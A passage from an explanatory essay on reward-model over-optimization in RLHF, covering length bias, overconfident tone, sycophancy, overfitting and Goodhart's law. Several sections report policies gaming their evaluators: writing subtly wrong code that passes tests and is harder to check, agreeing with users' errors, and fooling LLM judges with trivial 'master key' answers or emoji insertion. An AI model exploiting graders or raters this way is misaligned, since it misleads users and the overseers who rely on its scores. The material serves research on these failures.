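They then removed comparisons until the longer and the shorter answer won equally often. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. On Stack, the reward model still reached 61.9%, and a policy trained on it averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training. The simulated judges preferred its answers to those of the ordinary PPO policy in 57% of comparisons, so answers can improve without getting longer, at least for technical questions.

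Training against newer reward models still lengthens answers, but more of the improvement seems to be real. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained two small chat models against a reward model from 2025 and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model. Besides the raw win rate, the benchmark has a length-controlled one, which estimates what the win rate would be without the advantage of length. With RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers became 43% longer, while its raw win rate rose by 10.2 points and its length-controlled rate by 6.4. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers became 15% longer, while its raw rate rose by 7.6 points and its length-controlled rate by 5.5. On a second benchmark, MT-Bench, the Qwen model scored 6.4 both before and after training.

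Between three fifths and three quarters of the AlpacaEval gain therefore remains after the correction. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2% on WebGPT, which is a share of reward rather than wins, but it makes it unlikely that length still accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Huang and colleagues also list markdown formatting, emojis and certain stock phrases among the patterns that policies exploit, but they do not measure their effects.

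### A confident tone

Crowdworkers may rate a text as more accurate merely because it sounds sure of itself. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by giving five language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, with permission to look things up. The researchers then checked 300 answers themselves, spread over five styles of writing. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error:

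| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. With only about 60 checked answers per style, the differences between styles in the researchers' counts could be chance. The cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. It is much clearer that crowdworkers missed errors in assertive text, since the researchers found eleven times as many there.

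Ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness. By the covariance identity, a policy trained on such ratings should become more assertive. Hosking and colleagues offer some preliminary evidence of this. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models of the same rated quality. But the models differed in many other ways, and we can't tell from a correlation whether assertiveness raised the ratings or good answers tended to sound assertive.

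Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, removed this ambiguity by keeping the answer the same. They took answers from RewardBench, a collection of pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and appended a confidence score out of ten. One copy of each answer got a random score from 7 to 10 and the other got one from 0 to 3. An ordinary reward model and a model trained with DPO both consistently favoured the copy with the higher number, even for the worse answer of a pair, where high confidence shouldn't be rewarded.

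Ordinary preference data seldom include numerical confidence scores, so the reward models are unlikely to have learned this directly from raters. Perhaps a learned preference for confident wording generalized to high confidence scores. Policies trained with RLHF behaved as the identity predicts. When Leng and colleagues asked models for their confidence on multiple-choice questions, the models gave a range of scores before RLHF and mostly high ones after it. Ordinary PPO generally made answers more accurate but made the stated confidence less useful for spotting wrong ones. Tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance also push models toward high confidence.

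### Errors that raters don't catch

A confident tone makes raters overlook errors they could have found, and training can also favour errors they had little chance of finding. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares people's verdicts on a model's answers with the correct verdicts, before and after RLHF. Earlier experiments used fragile rewards that researchers designed to be exploited, but this one followed standard practice. On programming tasks, the trained models wrote partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators devised. Their programs were also harder to read and had fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

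None of this requires an intention to deceive. Suppose a policy writes 100 programs, 50 correct and 50 wrong, and the evaluators' tests catch 40 of the wrong ones. Selecting the programs that pass leaves 50 correct and 10 wrong. This raises the share of correct programs from 50% to 83%, but the tests now catch none of the wrong programs, down from 80%. All 60 remaining programs earn the same reward, so further selection by these tests can't raise the share of correct ones. If the wrong programs earn slightly more for some other reason, such as a neater explanation, they will start to displace the correct ones.

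In this example, the average program is better after training, but the evaluators' approval is a less reliable sign that a program is good. An evaluator who measured the tests' reliability on the starting policy's programs and still relied on that figure after training would badly overestimate how reliable the tests are.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. As with the tone effect, the rater rewards a pleasant quality over accuracy, but here the rewarded answer depends on the prompt. A sycophantic model confirms a claim to a user who believes it and denies the same claim to a user who doubts it. Preference data that represent both sides of an issue equally can therefore still teach a reward model to favor agreement.

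Shapira and colleagues work out when a bias in the raters becomes a bias in the reward. Their condition uses pairs of answers, one agreeing and one correcting, and the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer in each pair. A reward model that fits the raters exactly scores agreement higher on average precisely when the average of these log-odds is positive. That average can be negative even if raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. Suppose raters compare ten agreeing answers with the same correction. They prefer nine of them to the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth, which is absurdly flattering, only 1% of the time. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is slightly negative and the reward model would favour correction on average.

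The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

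They then applied best-of-n to a model that had not yet been through RLHF. As n increased, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. The researchers had measured the score differences on another model's answers, so they tested the prediction on answers they hadn't used to make it. The policy was also more sycophantic overall after PPO training than before.

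Reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, and optimization made the answers to those prompts more truthful. An average over all prompts can therefore hide the rise in sycophancy on the rest. The 30 to 40% figure can't be used to predict how often users will meet sycophancy, because the researchers instructed the model to produce equal numbers of agreeing and correcting answers. A policy that hardly ever agrees with a particular error will change little on that prompt under light optimization, because p(1 − p) is close to zero.

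Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters favour agreement. An agreeing answer may seem kinder or more supportive, or the raters may share the user's mistaken belief. If the second reason is important, sycophancy should be worse where the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers. The paper does not test this conjecture. The best-known case of sycophancy outside the laboratory is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

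### Features that only the scorer rewards

A reward model can also give high scores to features that its raters never favoured. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that accidentally learned to reward apologies. The policy began to apologize persistently, its reward went up, and the training run collapsed. They offer this as a single example and don't report how common the apologies became or how much reward they earned.

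If raters often prefer a polite refusal to a harmful answer, and refusals usually begin with an apology, then responses with apologies will tend to win in the preference data, and a reward model might learn to favor the apology itself. This is a guess, but if it is right, the apology is an example of a feature that accompanies quality in one setting and is useless in most others. A model can also put an apology before any answer, so the trick carries over to new prompts.

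In some systems, the scorer is a general-purpose language model instructed to act as a judge. Some of these judges' weaknesses come from how they divide text into tokens. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on these systems, describes how an unexpected character inside a word splits it into unusual tokens, which makes harmful content harder for a judge to recognize. The Emoji Attack exploits this by instructing the model being judged to put emojis in its answers.

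The most extreme result comes from *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), which tested a "null model" that ignores the prompt and always gives the same irrelevant response. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and a score of 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, while the Llama model that Huang and colleagues trained with RLOO reached 28.4% and 7.1. Correcting for length did not prevent the high win rate, because the null model's response did not win through its length.

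A constant answer doesn't depend on the prompt, so its generalization gap is zero apart from chance, but its proxy gap is very large.

People designed that answer, however, and ordinary training might never find it. Reweighting can only raise the probability of answers that the policy already produces, and a starting policy would almost never produce a long, specially constructed one. Ordinary training can find simpler tricks. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested ten trivial answers, which it calls "master keys", on model judges. GPT-4o accepted answers that contained only punctuation, such as a single colon, as correct in up to 35% of cases. Claude 4 Sonnet and o1 also made such errors, and models built specifically to provide rewards made them less often.

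A 35% error rate is enough to make gaming the judge worthwhile. If a policy's honest attempts at hard problems are right 30% of the time and the judge accepts every right answer, a lone colon that the judge accepts 35% of the time earns more on average and takes no work. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, the same research found that a policy learned such tricks on its own during training, and ended up writing little more than the phrases that usually open a model's reasoning. These were probably easy to find because the policy already started many answers with them and only had to stop early.

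GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet are no longer the strongest judges available, and newer ones may reject these particular answers. Training a judge on known tricks can also work very well against those tricks. The reward models introduced in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, which were trained this way, accepted almost none of the ten answers. But optimization will also make tricks that aren't on any published list more common, as long as the policy sometimes produces them and the judge accepts them.

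Human raters can help correct features of this kind. Anyone would choose a worked solution over an answer that is just a colon, so comparisons that include such answers would teach the reward model to score them low. But more comparisons from the same raters won't correct a preference for assertive errors, because the raters share it.

### How much of the score is earned?

An answer usually mixes features that deserve reward with features that don't. Suppose a user asks how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge. The short answer is "Usually about a week." A trained policy expands it in four steps. The table gives invented values for how much each step adds to the reward model's score, and how much it would add if the score reflected the preferences of careful, well-informed readers. Both columns use the first section's scale, on which a one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred.

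| Change to the answer | Reward model | Careful readers | Unearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds that the eggs should go into the fridge within two hours | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Restates the question and ends with a summary | +0.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Sets the advice out as a list | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| Changes "usually about a week" to "exactly seven days, guaranteed" | +0.4 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Total | +1.7 | +0.2 | 1.5 |

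The reward model predicts that people will prefer the long answer to the short one 85% of the time. Careful readers would prefer it 55% of the time. The long answer really is slightly better, because the advice about two hours is worth having, but nearly nine tenths of its lead in score is unearned. Training on this reward model would encourage all four changes. (The contribution of each change can depend on the order, since a list helps more once there is something to put in it.)

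The example also shows the limits of penalizing length. A length penalty would reduce the credit for the useful advice as well as the padding, and it would do nothing about the false guarantee, which is no longer than the phrase it replaced.

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may be more informative, and one of their results supports this. They drew eight answers from the untrained WebGPT model and kept the longest. These averaged 141 tokens, but the simulated judges preferred them to ordinary answers only 48% of the time. The policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. If the judges had cared only about length, the longer answers would have won more often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy from reaching its target length by repeating itself, so it had to write more descriptive answers instead. When they removed the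 penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

The 2% for WebGPT is the share of the reward gain that didn't depend on longer answers. It comes from comparing answers of equal length, which removes every benefit of length, including extra facts, so some of the other 98% may have been deserved. Finding out how much requires someone to judge what the added text contributes. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers only up to the point where repetition became a problem, which suggests that people can tell some padding from content.

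Style can also be a fair signal of accuracy. In the same study, the researchers found factual errors in 18.6% of answers written in complex language and 25.0% of those in simple language. Crowdworkers reported errors at about the same rate in both, so if anything they gave the complex answers too little credit for accuracy. The samples were again small.

Confidence deserves reward when it is informative. A doctor who is sure of a diagnosis should say so, and a model that hedged every correct answer would be of little use. The usual check is calibration, which compares stated confidence with the share of answers that are right. Suppose a model states 90% confidence for one set of answers and 60% for another, and is right 90% and 60% of the time. Users can use its confidence to decide which answers to verify. If it instead states 90% for every answer and is right 75% of the time, its accuracy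 may be the same, but users can no longer tell the two sets apart.

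## Is over-optimization just overfitting of the reward model?

Much of over-optimization, including the declines in the best-known experiments, is ordinary overfitting of the reward model, but not all of it is. The reward model learns from a finite number of comparisons and makes mistakes about answers unlike those it learned from, so optimization can favor answers that it wrongly scores highly. Memorization by the policy can't be the whole explanation, because best-of-n sampling can lower quality without changing the policy.

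### The case for calling it overfitting

The definition of overfitting applies closely to the reward model. Its training examples are pairs of answers, its metric is how well it predicts the raters' choices, and its new examples are the answers that the optimized policy writes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, defines a similar "reward-model generalization gap", which compares the reward model's prediction error on answers from the source of the preference data with its error on the optimized policy's answers.

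On this view, run B in the first section did have a large generalization gap, but the gap was in the reward model. Testing on held-out prompts could not reveal it because the same reward model scored the answers.

The experiment by Gao and colleagues supports the objection. Their labels contained no mistakes, because the gold score used to produce them was also the final measure of quality. The gold score must therefore have fallen because of how the proxies learned from correct labels, or because of what those labels left out.

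If all over-optimization were like this, the remedy would be more data, as it usually is for overfitting. Enough comparisons would close the proxy gap, and over-optimization would not need to be a separate concept.

### Three sources of error

Whether more data would help depends on why the reward model is wrong. Take one answer to one prompt, and four scores for it on a common scale:

- r, the score from the reward model,
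- r∞, the score from the same kind of model after unlimited comparisons of the same kind,
- h, the score that matches the raters' own choices when they compare this answer with others,
- g, the answer's score on the goal.

The total error is then

r − g = (r − r∞) + (r∞ − h) + (h − g).

The difference r − r∞ is sampling error, which comes from having too few comparisons. The difference r∞ − h is coverage error, which arises when the comparisons don't include answers like this one, so the model has to extrapolate no matter how many comparisons it gets. A reward model too small to represent the raters' preferences also adds to this difference, even on familiar answers. The difference h − g is label error, which arises when the raters reward something other than the goal.

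Suppose the four scores are 3.0, 2.6, 1.1 and 0.4. The reward model overrates the answer by 2.6 points, of which 0.4 are sampling error, 1.5 coverage error and 0.7 label error. More comparisons of the same kind could remove the 0.4 points of sampling error. Comparisons that include answers like this one could remove up to 1.9 points, the sampling and coverage errors combined. The 0.7 points of label error would remain however many comparisons the same raters made.

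Sampling error is ordinary overfitting, and held-out comparisons from the same source reveal it. Coverage error is overfitting only if "new examples of the same task" can include kinds of examples missing from training. A reward model whose only error is label error has learned exactly what the raters taught it, so label error is not a failure to learn.

A reply in the online discussion of Gao and colleagues' paper lists three similar gaps: reward models are less valid outside their training distribution, they don't capture their data perfectly, and the data don't necessarily reflect what people intend.

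### Too few comparisons

Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of several sizes on different amounts of preference data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance, and optimizing against them produced poor gold scores. Above that threshold, more data raised the gold scores and reduced the harm from over-optimization. Larger proxies generally improved faster with data, but they did not need much less data to pass the threshold. The researchers warn that this last result contradicts some of their internal findings.

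A small dataset also gives a reward model fewer training steps, which might have caused the threshold instead. To check, the researchers trained proxies for four passes through the same comparisons rather than one. This did not change the gold score, but a single pass through four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. The proxies had needed more data, not more training on the same data.

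The four-pass result also counts against memorization in the narrow sense. If repetition had made the proxies memorize their comparisons at the expense of everything else, the gold score should have dropped. Zhu and colleagues had warned that a reward model's error on held-out comparisons can start to rise after one pass. Both findings could be true if later passes mostly make a reward model overconfident. For example, doubling every score makes the model's predictions too extreme but doesn't change which of n answers scores highest.

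How much can more comparisons achieve? Aouad and colleagues derive a limit. They imagine a large stock of possible answers with independent, normally distributed gold scores, whose standard deviation is σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of these answers relevant. If a policy learns from M comparisons and moves at most K nats from a starting policy that ignores reward, its average gain in gold score is at most

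σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The part with K is the limit on gains from optimization in the second section. The part with M comes from counting the relevant answers in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to any one prompt. The data contain no information about other answers, so choosing among those gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the roughly 2pM relevant answers. The best of N draws from a normal distribution averages at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The 1 in the formula allows for choosing an average answer instead.

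The limit also indicates how much optimization a dataset can support. If every answer is relevant to every prompt (p = 1), 600 comparisons support moving the policy 7.1 nats from its starting point, and 300,000 support 13.3. Moving it further with the same data does not raise the expected gold score, and with a real reward model may lower it.

These returns diminish quickly. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises √log M by about 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. Doubling √log M from its value at M = 600 would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion.

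To test the formula over this range, the researchers trained each proxy for one pass through its data and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached. For their smallest proxies, with 0.6 billion parameters, the line a + b√log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A line in log M explained 99.0%, so these results barely distinguish the two formulas. A line in M explained only 57.1%. But with proxies of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and noiseless labels, √log M fit significantly better than log M.

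The 40% is the growth in √log M, not in the gold score, which can grow by a larger or smaller percentage because the fitted line has an intercept. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Part of the improvement may therefore be due to the wider range of subjects rather than the amount of data.

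Random mistakes by raters do not change this much. The same limit holds when the labels are noisy. In the runs where a third of the labels disagreed with the gold ranking, the peaks still followed the curve, though less closely. Random mistakes have no consistent direction on average, so more data can cancel them out. Label error, as defined above, is systematic, so it does not include these mistakes.

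Having too few comparisons limits how much optimization can improve quality, but it doesn't necessarily make quality fall. This follows from a step in the proof. Suppose a reward model gave each answer its expected gold score given the comparisons. An answer about which the comparisons give no information would get an average score, so optimization would not favor it. The policy's average gold score would then equal its average proxy score, however strong the optimization. Quality would level off once the policy had used all the information in the comparisons.

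In Gao's experiment it fell, so the proxies were not scoring unfamiliar answers that cautiously. They probably extrapolated from familiar answers, like the reward model in the second section that added points for every additional worked example.

### Comparisons that miss the optimized answers

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested what happens when many reward models learn from the same data. They pretrained the T5 language model at three sizes, with five copies of each size that differed only in random seed. The seed determined a copy's initial weights and the sample of text it read. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, with a different seed each time, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

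Two of the tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and helpful dialogue, used human preference data. The third took its reward from a model that judges whether a summary follows from its source. The table shows the 25 models' average accuracy on validation data, in percent, with the standard deviation between models.

| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Helpful dialogue | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
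| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

A developer who looked only at these figures could pick any of the 25 reward models. But when two models from different pretraining runs each scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time on both preference tasks, at every model size. Each model also gave its top-scoring answers higher scores than the other models did. Models from the same pretraining run scored those answers closer to the way it did, while models from other runs scored them much lower. The larger models showed this gap too.

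Reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries made the reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs diverge further as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

All the reward models for a task were trained on the same examples. When they score an answer differently, those examples were not enough to determine its score, and at least some of the models must be wrong. This is called coverage error, and it can occur even when error on validation data is low.

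Validation accuracy is a poor guide here because the answers that matter can be rare in the validation set. In the second section's example, overrating one answer in 10,000 was enough to mislead best-of-n. A validation set of 10,000 comparisons would contain about two such answers, and getting both comparisons wrong would lower accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimization, whatever mix of model size and training data produced it. This need not conflict with the T5 results, because two reward models can do equally well on average under optimization and still be wrong about different answers.

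If each reward model made different errors, averaging several models would cancel most of them. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this kind of averaging with ensembles of five reward models. They used the largest models to select Reddit summaries by best-of-n and measured how often the selected summaries beat the starting policy's. The win rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining run, and 90% with five from separate pretraining runs. The improvement shows that some errors differed between models and that part of the difference came from pretraining.

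Other errors were common to the whole ensemble. In the dialogue task, about 8% of the answers raters preferred were lists, as were about 8% of those they rejected. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Training against a single member had the same effect for three of the five. On Reddit summaries, the policy trained against the ensemble doubled the length of its summaries, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

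The lists show that an error shared by all the reward models need not come from the raters. Raters had shown no overall preference for lists, so the models probably extrapolated in the same wrong direction. Raters may, however, have liked lists for some prompts and disliked them for others, which these totals would hide. As the discussion reply mentioned above explains, regularization steers a model towards simple rules, which does not help if the simplest rule that fits the data is a bad one. Models with different seeds could all learn that rule and so make the same mistakes.

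Newer reward models have blind spots too. *HARVE* (2026) reports tests of eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of a good answer and a "hacked" one. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. But on particular types of hack, several did worse than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. On "hedge stripping", a 3-billion-parameter model scored the good answer higher in only 21% of pairs, a clear preference for the hacked answers. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most types, so size alone does not solve the problem. The test cannot show whether these preferences came from the raters or from extrapolation.

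The range of answers in a reward model's training data can matter even when the amount of data stays the same. In a 2022 experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained two policies against reward models that had learned from equal numbers of comparisons. Crowdworkers preferred the policy whose reward model had seen some answers from more heavily optimized policies. But training on data that targets known exploits may still leave others. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers retrained a reward model on data that targeted the exploits they had found. Its test accuracy stayed about the same, and the next policy still over-optimized it, mostly through different exploits.

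### Why a second reward model misses shared errors

Anthropic also tried to measure the reward model's errors directly, with a method Lambert presents in his lecture as a way of measuring over-optimization. The researchers split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one of these, the train model, and scored the policy's answers with both. This is the usual split between training and held-out data, applied to the comparisons instead of the prompts.

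The two scores agreed early in training. As the policy moved further from its starting point, the train model's score rose above the test model's. Anthropic called this divergence overfitting and also described the policy as over-optimized on the train model. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the policy had exploited errors that the train model had learned from its half of the data.

However, the split can reveal only errors that the two models do not share. Write the scores of an answer as

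train score = g + c + e₁

test score = g + c + e₂,

where g is the answer's quality, c is the error common to both models, and e₁ and e₂ are the errors peculiar to each. Subtracting one score from the other leaves e₁ − e₂. The common error cancels, however large it is, but it remains part of the true proxy gap, c + e₁.

Suppose that all these parts are independent and normally distributed, with variance 1 for quality, 0.5 for the common error and 0.5 for each model's own error. Among answers that score 2 points above average on the train model, each part of that score contributes to the lead in proportion to its variance, as with the noise in the second section. The test model's own error averages zero for these answers. The second row shows the result if more data reduce the variance of each model's own error to 0.1.

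| Variance of each model's own error | Train score | Test score | Quality | Gap between the models | True proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.25 | 0.13 | 0.75 |

More data improves the selected answers, but it improves the agreement between the models much more. The gap between the models falls by three quarters, while the true gap falls by only one quarter. A team that collected data until its two models agreed could think it had solved the problem when most of the error remained.

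Anthropic's two reward models learned from the same pool of raters and from answers by the same policies, and they started from language models with the same pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues point to the shared pretraining as a reason the split may understate reward hacking. Anthropic's researchers also acknowledged that correlated failures made their experiment inconclusive.

The T5 study found a similar effect when it changed the judge. One judge was a larger T5 reward model that had learned from the same preference data as the reward models used in training. The other was PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on those data. More over-optimization was visible during reinforcement learning when PaLM 2 was the judge. A judge trained on the same comparisons therefore seems to share some of the reward models' errors and so miss them.

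### When the labels are wrong

The gold-reward experiments exclude label error by design, which Gao and colleagues state is the main limitation of their work. They measured over-optimization due to the mismatch between the reward model and the labels, but not any due to a mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend. In an online post about the paper, they suggest that the part they left out "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty of outer alignment", the problem of giving a system an objective that matches human intentions. The experiments provide no evidence for or against this judgment.

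More data can make label error worse. Suppose raters prefer an assertive answer to a cautious one 60% of the time, while careful, well-informed readers would prefer the cautious one 60% of the time. On the first section's scale, the assertive answer should score 0.41 points lower, but the raters' choices put it 0.41 points higher. With 100 comparisons, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.20, so there is roughly a 2% chance that the reward model correctly scores the cautious answer higher. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.02, and the reward model will almost certainly wrongly score the assertive answer higher.

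*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) expresses a faulty reward as a weighted average:

r = w·q + (1 − w)·s,

where q is how acceptable an answer really is, s is some other feature that the preference data reward, and w, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward is aligned. With w = 0.7, an answer with q = 0.6 and s = 0.9 earns 0.69 and beats a better answer with q = 0.8 and s = 0.2, which earns 0.62. The paper introduces the formula for rewards estimated from finite data, where s may be an accident of the sample. But the raters may also value s for its own sake. In that case, further comparisons only estimate the same faulty r more precisely.

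Label error is also harder to observe than the other two. People who judged the heavily optimized summaries in 2020 saw that quality had fallen. This was a learning failure, because the reward model had failed to predict judgments like those it was trained on. But if a policy exploits the raters' mistakes, their ratings keep rising with the reward. The drop in quality appears only when someone checks the answers by a better method, as researchers did with the assertive answers and the faulty programs in the previous section. When an experiment uses raters, or a copy of them, as the final judge, over-optimization will therefore always look like a failure of the reward model's learning.

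### How much of it can data fix?

The objection is right about the gold-reward experiments. In those experiments the labels are correct and the labeller is the final judge, so a reward model that reproduced the labeller exactly would leave nothing to over-optimize. More data can reduce this part of the problem. Additional comparisons of the usual answers reduce sampling error, though with quickly diminishing returns. Reducing coverage error requires comparisons of the answers that optimization produces, and those answers change whenever the policy or the reward model changes.

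Overfitting of the reward model can't explain over-optimization that comes from errors in the raters' labels. A reward model could predict its raters perfectly on every possible answer and still reward confident mistakes that they can't detect. Training against it would then be the same as training against the raters themselves, and only better judgments could correct the target.

Even when over-optimization is caused by a learning failure, the right fix depends on whether the reward model or the policy overfitted. In Gao's experiment, giving the policy more prompts would not have corrected the proxy reward model's scores, because the reward model itself needed more information about the quality of answers.

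## Is overfitting itself a case of Goodhart's law?

Overfitting is a case of Goodhart's law if the law covers every score that stops tracking its goal when someone optimizes it. The score on a finite set of examples is a proxy for the score on all the cases a model will meet, and training can raise the first without raising the second. Overfitting is then one way of exploiting a proxy. The same formula describes both overfitting and optimizing a wrong metric. However, collecting new examples and scoring them in the same way exposes overfitting but does not correct a wrong metric.

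### The sample as a proxy

Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law in one sentence of their related-work section. In this view, the proxy is the score on a finite set of samples, and the goal also includes how well the model generalizes. In CoinRun, the proxy was the average score on the training levels, and the goal was a high average score across all the levels the generator could produce.

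A 2022 essay on efficiency and overfitting also treats overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law. Its "strong version of Goodhart's law" holds that optimizing a measure effectively will eventually make the goal it stands for worse, often worse than if nobody had optimized at all. According to a footnote, this goes beyond overfitting, which only requires the proxy to look better than the goal. The maze agents whose test reward stayed level, for example, had overfitted without this decline. The essay's writer later added that "overoptimization" was a good name for the decline.

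Overfitting can also make a model worse in absolute terms. The essay fits models of three sizes to the same ten points. A model with 4 parameters passes near the points in a smooth curve, and one with 10,000 passes through all of them and stays smooth in between. A model with 10 parameters has just enough freedom to hit every point, but only by swinging to extreme values everywhere else.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) formalize the distinction in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Under their weak law, over-optimizing is useless for the goal, and under their strong law it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. A test score averages thousands of bounded results, so its sampling error has a light tail. Merely choosing among models by test score should therefore inflate the chosen model's score without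 making the model worse.

### Wrong targets and opponents

Critics of the unified view accept that overfitting falls under Goodhart's law but not that the two are the same. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They describe two other effects besides the regressional and extremal ones.

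In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the measure or on one of its causes, and the action breaks the link to the goal. For example, a teacher who alters grades raises the measure without teaching students anything. In adversarial Goodhart, other agents with their own aims exploit the measure. The paper's example is a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras for the reward.

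Even if the officials had counted every dead cobra correctly, they could still have ended up with more live cobras. Their proxy had no sampling error, so a larger sample would not have helped.

The taxonomy also covers underfitting, the opposite of overfitting. Too few observations can cause extremal Goodhart, but Manheim and Garrabrant note that in machine learning it often comes from underfitting. The reward model in the second section underfit in this way by giving the same credit for every additional worked example.

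In an online exchange, one commenter argued that the standard examples of Goodhart's law involve adversaries trying to break the proxy, and that overfitting involves no adversary. This objection is weaker than the one based on the cobra count, because experiments on leaderboards have shown that an adversary can attack a finite sample too.

### The best of 100 checkpoints

Suppose a team saves 100 checkpoints of a model, scores them all on one test set and releases the winner. All the checkpoints are in fact equally good, with a true accuracy of 70%. On 2,100 questions, each score then has a standard error σ of one point. Treat these errors as independent and normal, and let m be the average error of the best of n scores. For any t > 0,

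e^(tm) ≤ E[e^(t · largest error)] ≤ n · e^(t²σ²/2).

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second holds because the largest of n positive numbers is at most their sum, and each term has an average of e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives m ≤ (log n)/t + tσ²/2. The right side is smallest at t = √(2 log n)/σ, where the bound becomes

m ≤ σ√(2 log n).

For 100 checkpoints, the bound is 3.0 points and the exact average is 2.5, so the team will announce an accuracy of about 72.5% for a model that gets 70% of new questions right. The team has overfitted the test set, even though it didn't train the model on any test questions.

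Real checkpoints usually make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it, as would using four times as many questions. The inflation also nearly disappears when one checkpoint is much better than the rest. A checkpoint that is five points better, for example, scores highest almost every time despite the noise.

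Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, extend the bound to people who explore their data before deciding what to report. An analyst might plot the data, discard some variables and then choose the strongest correlation. Their bound on the resulting inflation is

σ√(2I),

where I is the mutual information, in nats, between the analyst's choice and the noisy estimates. It measures how strongly the choice depends on the noise. An analyst who decides in advance what to report has I = 0 and no inflation. Picking the highest of n equally good scores with independent errors gives I = log n, which brings back the formula for checkpoints.

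The limit on reward in the second section, σ√(2K), has the same form, and Aouad and colleagues trace it to Russo and Zou's analysis. Mutual information is itself a KL divergence, which compares how choices and scores occur together with how they would if the choice didn't depend on the scores. K likewise compares a policy trained on the reward with the starting policy. Both formulas limit how far selection can shift an average, given how much the selection depends on the quantity being selected for.

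Both results also assume tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the reward bound under this assumption about the starting policy's rewards, and Russo and Zou make the same assumption about the noise in the estimates.

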